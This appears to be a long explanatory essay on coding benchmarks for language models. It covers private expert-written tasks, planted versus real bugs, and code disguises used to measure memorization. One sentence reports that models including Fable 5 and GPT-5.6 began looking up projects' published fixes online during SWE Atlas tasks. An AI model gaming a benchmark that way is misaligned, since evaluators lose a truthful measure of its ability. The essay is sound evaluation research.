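Newly written tasks don't require a company to share its code. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers from the freelance network Toptal write 100 tasks, then published 24 and kept 76 private. All but two of the tasks are new changes to unmodified open-source projects. The engineers could not use a bug that anyone had already fixed in public, and each had to write a working solution.

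A typical task description has 148 words, and a typical solution changes 471 lines. The engineers also wrote a grader for each task, which gives partial credit. Each criterion has a weight w, and the weights add up to 1. If the change earns a share c of each criterion, then

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Some criteria are compulsory, and failing one caps the score, for example at 0.6. In 14 tasks, breaking a basic condition, such as the requirement to leave the project's own tests unchanged, reduces the score to zero.

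Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fable 5.1 came third with 46.5%, and the weakest of the seven models scored 32.2%. These scores include partial credit, so they look high compared with a resolution rate. Opus 5.5 earned full marks in only 26.6% of its runs.

That is far below the 95% or more that leading models now score on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the difference can't be attributed to memorization, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard. The solutions are also several times longer than typical SWE-bench fixes.

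The researchers compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. But they acknowledge that the projects are public and that models have probably trained on the projects' code. In their words, the benchmark tests "problem solving in familiar-looking code". Models can't rely on memory of the particular fix, but they keep any advantage from knowing the project. Some tasks also start from unresolved public issues whose discussions may already contain ideas for a solution.

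A new description isn't enough if the solution is already public. Scale's engineers wrote the tasks in *SWE Atlas*, but the solutions to its test-writing and refactoring tasks exist in the original projects. According to an update on the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard, Scale later changed the test-writing tasks because models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the projects' fixes online.

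Vrdoljak and colleagues checked their graders more carefully than the builders of most earlier benchmarks did. Every grader had to give the author's solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For 35 tasks, they also tested directly for overly strict grading by writing a different correct solution and confirming that the grader accepted it. The other 65 tasks did not have this check.

On a task for the CirC compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be extremely hard, or its grader may reject good answers. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right if the task is one of the 76 private ones.

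Newly written tasks also lack part of what made real-bug benchmarks attractive. Engineers chose these changes for being difficult and easy to grade, so the tasks aren't a sample of the bugs that occur in practice. They also don't test bug detection, since the description specifies what needs to change.

### Checking a test that outsiders can't see

The main objection to private tests is that readers have to trust whoever runs them. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because Scale had published them, but nobody outside OpenAI can audit its own "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which it reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra points out that the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe what the test contained or how OpenAI had checked it.

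The organisation that holds the tasks may also have an interest in the result. OpenAI writes private tests for models it sells. Scale is not a model developer, but Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads Scale's leaderboard for the public tasks. There is no evidence that Scale favoured the model. Anyone who doubts its score can rerun the 731 public tasks, but a score on the commercial tasks would be much harder to challenge.

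Private tasks also become less secret as they are used. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the task description and parts of the code to the company that runs it. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran their 76 private tasks about five times on each of seven models. The reference solutions and graders stayed hidden, but a company that kept the descriptions could have its own engineers solve the tasks and train on the results. Deng and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the public tasks because they were worried about leaks. They ran open models on their own machines, which avoided the problem.

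Private tests are also small and expensive. Thirty-nine engineers worked on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only 17 of them have a task in the final 100, and a model's score still has a margin of error of three to six points. Private code is hard to obtain, so a benchmark may represent only the firms willing to sell it. Results from eighteen startups are weak evidence about performance at a bank, a hospital, or Google, which keeps most of its code in a single huge repository with its own tools.

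An independent organisation with no model to sell could address some of these objections by holding the tasks, letting rival companies' engineers inspect the graders under a confidentiality agreement, and running every model itself. This would deal with conflicts of interest and make faulty tests easier to find. The companies would still receive the task descriptions unless they let the organisation run their models on its own computers, though they could agree not to keep them.

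Ganhotra proposes a more modest rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and would apply it to companies' internal tests too. Every score would come with the results of a manual review, any unstated requirements in the tests, the precautions against leaks, and a second score on the cleaner tasks if task quality varies. A company could publish most of this without revealing the tasks. Public benchmarks often fall short of this rule too. OpenAI didn't release its verdicts on individual tasks from either audit, so other evaluators can't remove the ones it judged broken.

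Publishing some tasks and hiding the rest is a useful compromise. Outsiders can inspect the published tasks, and if the evaluator chose them at random, their quality indicates the quality of the rest. A model that does much better than its rivals on the published tasks has probably trained on them. But detecting this takes a lot of tasks. With ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public and 76 private tasks, the margin of error on the difference between a model's two scores is about 11 points.

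Evaluators can also rotate the tasks by publishing old private ones and writing new ones to replace them. Publication would let outsiders check the grading behind past scores, although only after people had used those scores to choose a model. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to write more tasks and periodically retire the public ones. Rotation requires a steady supply of new tasks, and an engineer has to write each one, solve it and build a grader that accepts other people's solutions.

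## The case for planted bugs

Planting a bug takes much less work than writing a test task from scratch, because the researcher only has to break a program that already works. No developer has ever fixed the new bug, so there is no published fix for a model to memorize. The changed lines show exactly where the bug is. Researchers can plant as many bugs as they like and choose the type, the place and roughly how hard each one is to find, whereas a collection of real bugs contains only those that developers happened to introduce and later fixed.

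Planted bugs are especially convenient for testing detection. A researcher can show a model the same function with and without the bug, and if the model flags both versions, it hasn't detected the bug. The main doubt is whether success on planted bugs predicts success on real ones.

### Changing code by rule

The oldest method changes code according to a fixed rule, such as replacing one operator with another. Researchers call the changed program a mutant. The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. In Python it could look like this:

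```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

Replacing `<` with `>` makes the function return the larger number, so a test that expects `smaller(1, 2)` to be 1 fails. Deleting the condition makes the function always return `b`, which the same test catches but a test of `smaller(2, 1)` misses.

In a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, replacing `<` with `<=` changes nothing, because the function returns the same value when the numbers are equal. No test can detect the change. If a researcher counted it as a bug, a model that correctly called the code sound would be marked wrong. Each planted bug therefore needs a test that fails because of it.

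### Bugs that people write to deceive a reviewer

People can plant subtler bugs than a rule can. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to add bugs to ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI also gave them access to a critic, a model that comments on code, and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

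Suppose a function may open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. A correct check compares whole folder names:

```python
os.path.commonpath([path, "/safedir"]) == "/safedir"
```

A deceptive version compares only the first few characters:

```python
path.startswith("/safedir")
```

This version looks reasonable and works for most paths, but it also accepts `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`. ChatGPT made this mistake in one of the paper's examples, and a contractor could easily plant it.

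Checking planted bugs against a critic model makes them harder to find, but it also skews the test toward bugs that the critic misses. That was reasonable for OpenAI, which mainly wanted training material. In a benchmark for comparing rival models, it would put the critic and closely related models at a disadvantage.

### Bugs that models write

Language models can now plant bugs for a few cents each. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) produced 50,137 bugs in 128 Python projects for about $1,360 and 20 hours of one researcher's time. The team wanted the bugs mainly for training coding agents, but the same methods can produce bugs for a benchmark.

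They used five methods and kept a change only if it broke at least one test that had passed before:

| Method | Changes that broke a test | Bugs kept | Median lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule alters the code | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| A model adds a bug to a function on request | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |
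| A program combines several planted bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |

For the second method, the instructions suggest kinds of mistake, such as changing the order of a calculation. A model might turn the first of these lines into the second:

```python
total = (price + tax) * quantity
total = price + tax * quantity
```

For two items that each cost 10 plus 1 in tax, the total falls from 22 to 12. In the third method, the model is given a function's name and description and writes the function from scratch. It isn't asked to add a bug, but it sometimes makes a mistake.

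*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of accidental bugs to whole projects. It asked an agent to add a feature to a project without breaking existing behavior, and recorded a bug whenever the project's existing tests failed. For example, an agent might add word counting by making `load(path)` return both a text and its length. Any older code that expects only the text would then break, perhaps in another file.

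For comparison, they also told the same agent to plant bugs deliberately. They then had three models try to repair both kinds, along with SWE-smith bugs and bugs that other researchers had made by reversing developers' commits:

| Model | Reversed commits | SWE-smith | Deliberate bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
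| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the bugs in the last two columns, so its scores there may not be typical. But GPT-5's scores were also lowest on the accidental bugs.

Harder bugs are not necessarily more realistic. When Sonwane and colleagues used a language model to sort the bugs by type, the mix of accidental bugs was closer to SWE-bench's, while SWE-smith had too many logic and condition faults. But the accidental bugs were far less like real ones in size. The change that introduced an accidental bug touched 4.2 files on average and added a net 416 lines, because it contained a whole new feature, compared with 1.2 files and about six lines for SWE-bench Verified. A model could also pass the old tests by deleting the feature, which would rarely be an acceptable repair.

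### Mutants and real bugs in Defects4J's projects

The best-known evidence in favour of mutants is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), in which Just, Jalali and colleagues studied the 357 real bugs in the first version of Defects4J. They made about 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs. For each real bug, they compared the project's tests with and without a test that exposes the bug. If that test also caught a mutant that the other tests had missed, they called the bug "coupled" to mutants.

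By this measure, 73% of the real bugs were coupled. But a test that runs new lines of code will usually catch some mutants in those lines, whatever its purpose. Of the tests that ran new lines, 94% caught at least one extra mutant, compared with 59% of the others. The 73% therefore partly reflects how much code the tests ran.

The researchers examined the other 95 bugs by hand and judged that better rules could have imitated 32 of them, including cases where a developer had swapped two arguments or called `indexOf` instead of `lastIndexOf`. They could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the real bugs. In 37 of these, the developers had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm and had to rework it. Another seven contained extra code that the developers had to remove, and in five the code called a wrong but related method. The other 14 included numerical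 errors, misused libraries and faults that depended on the surrounding code.

One of the numerical errors was in Math, a Java library. The code checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them:

```java
if (u * v == 0)
```

In Java, the product of two large integers can overflow to exactly zero. The developers' fix checks each number separately. Changing an operator elsewhere in the program wouldn't produce a comparable mistake.

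These gaps come from using fixed rules. Some matter less now because a language model can call the wrong method or write a poor algorithm, especially when it has to write a whole function.

Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically. Sets that caught more mutants were generally better at exposing real bugs, even when the researchers compared two sets using only mutants in code that both ran. This is good evidence for using mutants to compare tests, but much weaker evidence for using them to compare language models, because a test runs the code while a reviewer has to notice the mistake by reading it. The same test may catch both a reversed comparison and a flawed algorithm, even if one is harder for a reviewer to see.

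Andrews (2005) had already found that mutants gave results similar to those for real bugs, whereas hand-planted bugs seemed harder to detect than real ones. Just and colleagues point out that only one program in that study contained real bugs. Still, the result suggests that planted bugs aren't always easier to detect, and that their difficulty depends on who plants them and how.

### Fuzzers that found only the planted bugs

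Planted bugs were much worse substitutes for real ones in research on fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers for a total of 83.5 years of processor time. The fuzzers triggered 3,421 planted bugs but found none of the at least 50 publicly reported real bugs in the same programs.

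The zero exaggerates the difference. Most of the real bugs were visible only with a memory checker, which the researchers hadn't turned on. Seventeen others, in the network tool tcpdump, could be triggered only with command-line options that the experiment didn't use. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four real bugs in a program called file.

The positions of the bugs explain more. A tool called LAVA planted most of them, and it can only put a bug on a path the program takes for some known input. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code the fuzzers reached easily. But a fuzzer had to get through at least two more functions to reach two of the real bugs in the program `file`.

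The planted bugs also had artificial triggers. Many caused a crash only when part of the input matched a particular number:

```c
if (x == 0xe2d6e451) crash();
```

The popular fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own, but 655 when it had a list of the numbers that appeared in each program. The researchers had added triggers that combined three values, such as x × y − z = C, to make the bugs harder to find. Some fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which left a simple equation in the third.

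Bundt and colleagues would still keep planted bugs because they are easy to make in large numbers and useful for comparing fuzzers. But their experiment can't show whether a fuzzer that finds more planted bugs will also find more real ones, because no fuzzer found any of the real bugs.

### OpenAI's critics on inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested language models on both planted and real bugs in 2024. Their critic, CriticGPT, belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are out of date, but the study's design is still worth attention.

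One test set contained bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's answers. The other contained ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had noticed while rating its answers. Contractors compared several reviews of each piece of code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's review to a human's more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs and 62.8% of the time on the natural ones.

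CriticGPT's smaller lead on natural bugs may reflect better human reviews rather than worse reviews from the model. These percentages compare CriticGPT with people, and people did better on the natural bugs than on the inserted ones. We should expect this, because a person had already caught every bug in the natural set. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

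Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained planted bugs, and it outperformed ordinary ChatGPT by a wider margin on planted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers found that it had learned not to mention types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Models tuned to a benchmark of planted bugs could likewise become worse at noticing types of error that the benchmark leaves out.

The study also shows why researchers like planted bugs. Contractors agreed more often about which review was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because the ratings were less consistent.

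### Newer comparisons of the same reviewers

The cleanest recent comparison is *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), in which 12 models reviewed 42 small chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Each design had a correct version, a mutant with one changed operator, and a failed attempt by another language model to write it. The reviewers saw one version at a time and couldn't run it.

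| | Bugs missed | Correct versions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Natural bugs | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 22% |
| Mutants | 9 of 504 (1.8%) | 21% |

The models missed natural bugs three times as often as planted ones, and ten of the 12 models missed natural bugs more often. The reviewers and designs were the same for both kinds of bug, so neither can explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug such as a changed operator is a single visible fault, whereas a model's mistaken code looks right.

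However, the natural bugs came from language models, not human developers. Most of the reviewers also missed very few bugs of any kind. On the benchmark's full set of 114 designs, Llama 3.3 accounted for 30 of the 59 missed bugs, so the comparison doesn't reveal much about the strongest models.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Across the full set, the 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the bugs, so it would have ranked near the top on a test that contained only buggy code, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs.

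Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reported a far larger gap. They gave five models 100 planted bugs and 50 pull requests that had fixed real bugs. They scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's comments that identify a listed bug) and recall (the share of listed bugs that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

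The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with planted bugs can overstate ability by a factor of up to 12.

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the two sets differed in too many other ways. The median planted change was five lines long, while the median real pull request was 117. A program had labelled the real bugs by marking all the code that the fix removed or changed, which would include any tidying up. The real samples were also the pull requests that fixed the bugs, so the models may have been reviewing code that no longer contained the bugs.

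Another result in the same paper suggests that these problems matter a great deal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real pull requests, for which people had chosen the comments a good reviewer should make. That is less than half its score on planted bugs, but more than five times its score on the automatically labelled ones.

### What is hard to plant

Planted bugs tend to be local. When Yang and colleagues asked a model to add a bug, it typically edited three lines of one function. Combining several such bugs makes the task longer, but it doesn't produce the kind of fault that arises when two distant parts of a program are based on different assumptions.

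Planted bugs can also carry traces of how they were made. Models tended to add comments pointing out the bugs they had just planted, so Yang and colleagues had to tell them not to. LAVA's bugs use functions with names like `lava_get`. Less obvious traces may remain after a researcher removes these. McAleese and colleagues trained models to recognise code that a contractor had altered. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better. A capable reviewer could score well by noticing that someone has edited the code, without understanding why it is wrong.

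Omissions are hard to plant for a different reason. A researcher can delete a check for missing input only if the developers wrote one, and many real omissions concern situations that nobody considered. Misunderstood requirements are harder still, because the program may do exactly what its author intended, and the author may have written the tests and documentation from the same misunderstanding. To plant such a bug, someone would have to invent a plausible misunderstanding and carry it through the code, tests and documentation.

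The filter that makes planted bugs reliable also makes them less realistic. SWE-smith and BugPilot keep a bug only if the project's existing tests catch it, but Rafi and colleagues' work on Defects4J suggests that bugs that reach users have usually got past those tests. The discarded changes probably include many harmless ones, but also some of the subtle bugs that would have been the best test of bug detection.

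Learning from real fixes could make planted bugs more natural. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a model trained on reversed bug fixes to turn correct code into the kind of faulty code that people had written. Evaluators judged the bugs from the model's two versions more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest advantage.

### When a model remembers the original

A model can still rely on memorized code when a bug is planted in a well-known project. Suppose a researcher deletes the `@` from Django's username pattern, so that Django rejects email addresses as usernames. Nobody has published a fix for that bug, but the correct pattern is in every recent copy of Django. A model that has memorized the pattern could notice the missing character without working out which usernames Django ought to accept.

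The same memory would also help a model repair the bug. In SWE-smith, the solution is effectively to undo the planted change, so the reference fix is code that was already public. In this respect, a new bug planted in old code is a worse test than a real bug that developers fixed after the model's training ended.

Memory could also account for part of Mahmud's result. The correct designs came from a public benchmark, and he warns that they may be in the models' training data. A mutant differs from the public design by one operator, while a design that a language model wrote badly may differ throughout. A reviewer that had memorized the originals would therefore find the mutants easier to catch, even if they were no more obvious than the other bugs. To separate these explanations, a researcher could plant the same kinds of bug in public code and comparable private code, and see whether the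 models lose their advantage on the private code.

Planting bugs in private or newly written code would avoid the problem, but the evaluator has to obtain that code. Planted bugs also become public if researchers release them, as the SWE-smith team did, though they are easy to replace.

### Choosing between planted and real bugs

| | Planted bugs | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Often small and local; omissions and misunderstandings are rare | Developers made them, though benchmarks favour bugs with clear fixes and tests |
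| Certainty of labels | The planted fault's location is certain | The fix shows the location, but may include unrelated changes |
| Cost | Under three cents each in SWE-smith, plus setup | More than an hour and a half of work each in BugsInPy; less with automation |
| Contamination | The bug is new, but the original code may be familiar | The fix may be familiar unless it is private or newer than the model |
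| Control of difficulty | Researchers choose the type, place and size | Researchers can only select from bugs that occurred |

Neither planted nor natural bugs have perfect labels. *Fuzzle*, a paper on generating tests for fuzzers, points out that the original program may already contain other bugs, and that planting one can accidentally introduce more. Natural bugs can be mislabelled too. Mahmud found six designs that had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before he removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs the models had supposedly missed.

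Researchers can also build a detection test from real bugs by tracing each one to the change that introduced it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents CRBugBench, whose bugs come from public and private projects and were confirmed when people later fixed them. A model reviews the pull request that introduced each bug, including some bugs that the original human reviewers missed. This test is much more realistic than one built from mutants, although a model may remember the later fixes in the public projects.

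A sensible compromise is to use planted bugs for large, controlled experiments and check the ranking of models on a smaller set of fresh or private real bugs. Evidence on whether rankings hold across kinds of bug is mixed. In BugPilot, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o rank in the same order on all four kinds of bug, but they are far apart in ability. In Kumar and colleagues' results, Minimax M2.7 came second of five on planted bugs and last on real ones, though its real-bug score (0.007) was almost the same as that of the model above it (0.008).

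## How much of a repair score is memory: tests that disguise the code

Several research teams have tested models on the same bug twice, once in its original code and once in a disguised version, to separate the effect of memorization from the difficulty of the bug.

The disguise is a behaviour-preserving rewrite, which changes how code looks but not what it does. For example, this function should return the largest number in a list, but it returns 0 if all the numbers are negative:

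```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

New names and a reversed comparison leave the bug in place:

```python
def top_value(items):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        if result < item:
            result = item
    return result
```

The same repair works in both versions, which is to start from the first number in the list instead of 0. A model that understands the code should be able to fix either one, while a model that relies on a memorized fix may fail on the unfamiliar version. The researchers measure

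fall = success on the original code − success on the rewritten code

Lost recall is only one possible cause of a fall. The new version may be harder to read, or the rewriting may have broken something. To allow for this, researchers can make the same kinds of change to bugs that the model can't have memorized:

memory effect = fall on old bugs − fall on new bugs

Success usually falls when researchers disguise the code, but the size of the fall varies widely, and few studies include new bugs for comparison.

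### Small changes to Defects4J functions

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on Defects4J. It used nine kinds of code change that people had rated as natural. Three replaced the names of functions, parameters and variables with synonyms, such as `result` in place of `total`. The other six changed the structure, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop.

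The models received the faulty function, its documentation, one failing test and the error report, so they didn't have to find the bug. The researchers prompted each model ten times with the original function and ten times with the rewritten one. Commercial models wrote five patches per prompt and open models wrote one. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of its patches passed all the tests.

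| Model | Bugs counted | Original | Rewritten | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 27% |
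| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 56% |

The paper's summary reports drops in success rate ranging from 4.1% for GPT-4o to 15.98% for Llama 3.1. These are percentage points, not relative changes, and Llama lost nearly half of its original success rate. Results on some individual bugs changed far more than the averages. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bug 15 in the jsoup library on all ten original prompts and on none of the rewritten ones.

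The averages include only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form. This exaggerates the falls, because some of those fixes were lucky. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing each bug in a group on any try. In ten tries it will fix about 46% of the bugs at least once, and its average on those will be about 13%. Ten more tries on those same bugs, with the code unchanged, would average about 6%. StarCoder2's average fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so luck could explain most of its fall. Luck matters much less for models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fixed most of its bugs reliably.

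De Koning and colleagues also tested the three commercial models on GitBug-Java, whose fixes date from 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 0.3 and 1.8 points higher on the rewritten code, while GPT-4o mini scored 8.7 points lower. The formula therefore gives a memory effect of about five or six points for the first two models and a negative one for GPT-4o mini.

Those estimates are very rough because the models had fixed only 37, 17 and 15 of the GitBug-Java bugs. For GPT-4o, which fixed 17, variation between repeated prompts alone could move the difference by six or seven points either way. The developers' fixes also date from just before the training cutoffs that De Koning and colleagues give for these models, so some may have been in the training data.

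### Whether familiar code suffers more

If scores fall because models lose recall, they should fall most on the code a model knows best. De Koning and colleagues checked this using the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the original files, which is low when a text is familiar to a model. They could do this only for the four open models.

Within the more familiar half of the bugs, those with a lower NLL did tend to show a larger fall. The correlation was 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. StarCoder2's result could be due to chance because it covers so few bugs.

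This relationship is modest, though the paper's summary calls it strong. Squaring Gemma's correlation suggests that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in how far its success fell. The correlations also leave out the half of the data with the least familiar bugs. For three of the four models, the falls grew again on those bugs, which memory can't explain. De Koning and colleagues suggest that small changes easily disrupt models that are already unsure of the code.

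### Renaming a whole repository

Chen and colleagues used a much heavier disguise in their 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. It has four levels:

1. A language model rewords the issue, and a second model and a human engineer check that nothing important has changed.
2. A program renames the project's files, folders, classes and functions. It replaces parts of names consistently, so that if `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.
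3. Another program changes the order of functions and classes within files.
4. A model rewrites the code near the bug in a different way, without fixing it.

A translation layer between the agent and the real repository does the renaming. It shows the agent only the new names and translates the agent's commands back before running them. The researchers ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

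| Model | Original | Reworded issue | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |

With all four levels, success fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its result isn't comparable with the others, which cover all 500. Testing it on the other 200 would have been useful, because the fall there should be smaller if memory is the cause.

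Renaming lowered scores the most and accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop. De Koning and colleagues had found that renaming alone rarely lowered scores, except Gemma's, but the two results are compatible because the experiments differed. De Koning and colleagues replaced a few names with synonyms in a function the model had already been given, while Chen and colleagues renamed an entire project that the agent had to search. Chen and colleagues also applied the reordering and rewriting only to the files or code that the reference fix changes, so those levels had less opportunity to lower scores.

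### What the agents did with the extra effort

The disguise also increased the number of actions the agents took per task, by 76% for GPT-5.4 mini and 116% for DeepSeek. Over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project by moving between folders, searching, reading files or running small experiments. The rest were for editing and testing.

In one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch in the original and disguised repositories, but it took 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised one. Django automatically creates a method that returns the readable label for a field's value, and a user had reported that this method overwrote one they had written. In the original repository, the agent searched for part of the method's name in the folder where Django keeps its database code and found the fault quickly. In the disguised repository, it listed folders, searched the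 source and test files, and kept checking after it had found the right code.

This looks more like losing knowledge of the project than losing a memorized fix. The program had translated the issue too, so the agent could still search for the names it mentioned, but it could no longer use a familiar layout to work out where to look. Memorized fixes therefore can't account for the whole fall in success.

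Chen and colleagues also tested recall directly. They gave each model a task's identifier and revealed the issue in pieces, from general to specific, without showing any code. After each piece, human experts checked whether the model had produced task-specific details that weren't in the prompt. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks. But that figure includes naming the right file or function, which Liang and colleagues had shown can come from knowing the project. Models recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18% of the tasks, which is better evidence of memorized fixes. Neither figure measures how often models succeeded only because of recall.

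### The same disguise on new tasks

The study's most important check used 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the full disguise and the same number without it. It took 8% more actions on the disguised versions, compared with 76% more on SWE-bench Verified.

If the disguise had simply made code harder to work with, success should have fallen on the new tasks too. The result therefore suggests that GPT-5.4 mini's score fell 11.2 points on SWE-bench Verified mostly because the code was no longer familiar.

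But with only 19 successes, a change would be hard to detect. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini lost about 24% of its successes when the code was disguised. The same proportion of 19 would be four or five tasks, which could easily go unnoticed. If the two versions had produced different outcomes on ten of the 110 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly six percentage points. Chen and colleagues also ran this check on only one model.

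The new tasks also differ from the old ones because most come from projects less famous than Django, so the model had less knowledge of them to lose. Chen and colleagues noticed that the extra effort was greater in older, widely used projects. The comparison therefore measures the value of ordinary knowledge of a project as well as memory of fixes. Even new code can be familiar, since Wu and colleagues found strong signs of memorization in about 15% of repositories created after the training cutoffs of the models they tested.

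A second experiment in the study suggests that disguising code makes it harder for models to understand. Chen and colleagues disguised three other projects and asked questions about how their code worked. The models had no bug fixes to remember for this task, but GPT-5.4 mini's average score still fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100. DeepSeek's score barely changed.

### Moving Defects4J bugs into new settings

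*BloomAPR* (Ma, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger falls. It tested two repair systems, ChatRepair and CigaR, with six language models each on 217 Defects4J bugs. Both systems revise their patches using compiler errors and test results. A bug counted as fixed if a patch passed the available tests.

They tested the original bugs, then renamed the functions and variables in two ways. One replaced each name with a hash, a string of meaningless characters. The other used new names from GPT-4o, which could be misleading. They also had a model write small new programs with similar bugs, and planted bugs with the same underlying cause in other real projects. Later they repeated the experiment with three models on 190 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, using the repair system SWE-agent. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates in each setting.

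| Setting | Defects4J | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 54–83% | 32–61% |
| Meaningless names | 22–58% | 24–49% |
| Reworded names | 28–56% | 24–55% |
| Similar bug in a small new program | 72–94% | 88–96% |
| Same underlying cause in another real project | 3–23% | 58–72% |

Only the renamed versions keep the same bug in the same program, so only they come close to testing memory. The small programs were easier than the originals, and their tests were weak. Ma and colleagues examined 600 results from this setting by hand and found that the systems had produced a valid repair in only 43.5% of cases on average.

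Planting bugs in other real projects can't measure memorization, because the change of setting affected the results at least as much as familiarity could have. The planted bugs were much harder than the originals on Defects4J, which would fit a large memory effect, but easier on SWE-bench Lite. Ma and colleagues suggest that SWE-agent did better because it could see the whole repository, while ChatRepair and CigaR could not.

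Renaming lowered success significantly in all 24 comparisons on Defects4J, but some of that drop came from mistakes caused by memory. On a bug in the Java library Compress, both repair systems, running GPT-3.5, kept putting the original function names back into the renamed code, even after compiler errors and failed tests. The model evidently knew the original code, but relying on it here led to patches that couldn't work. A model with no memory of the project wouldn't have made this mistake, so the drop from the original to the renamed version overstates how much memory had helped.

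A small follow-up suggests that these repair systems were also unstable. Ma and colleagues took three bugs that every combination of system and model had fixed, and only added or removed comments. The names and code stayed the same, so any memorized fix should still have been easy to recognise, but the systems fixed the bugs in only 74 of 144 runs. Three bugs are too few for a general estimate, and some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers don't report rerunning the unchanged versions. But if editing comments can have this much effect, lost recall can't explain all of the drop in fixes after renaming.

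### Harder code without any memory

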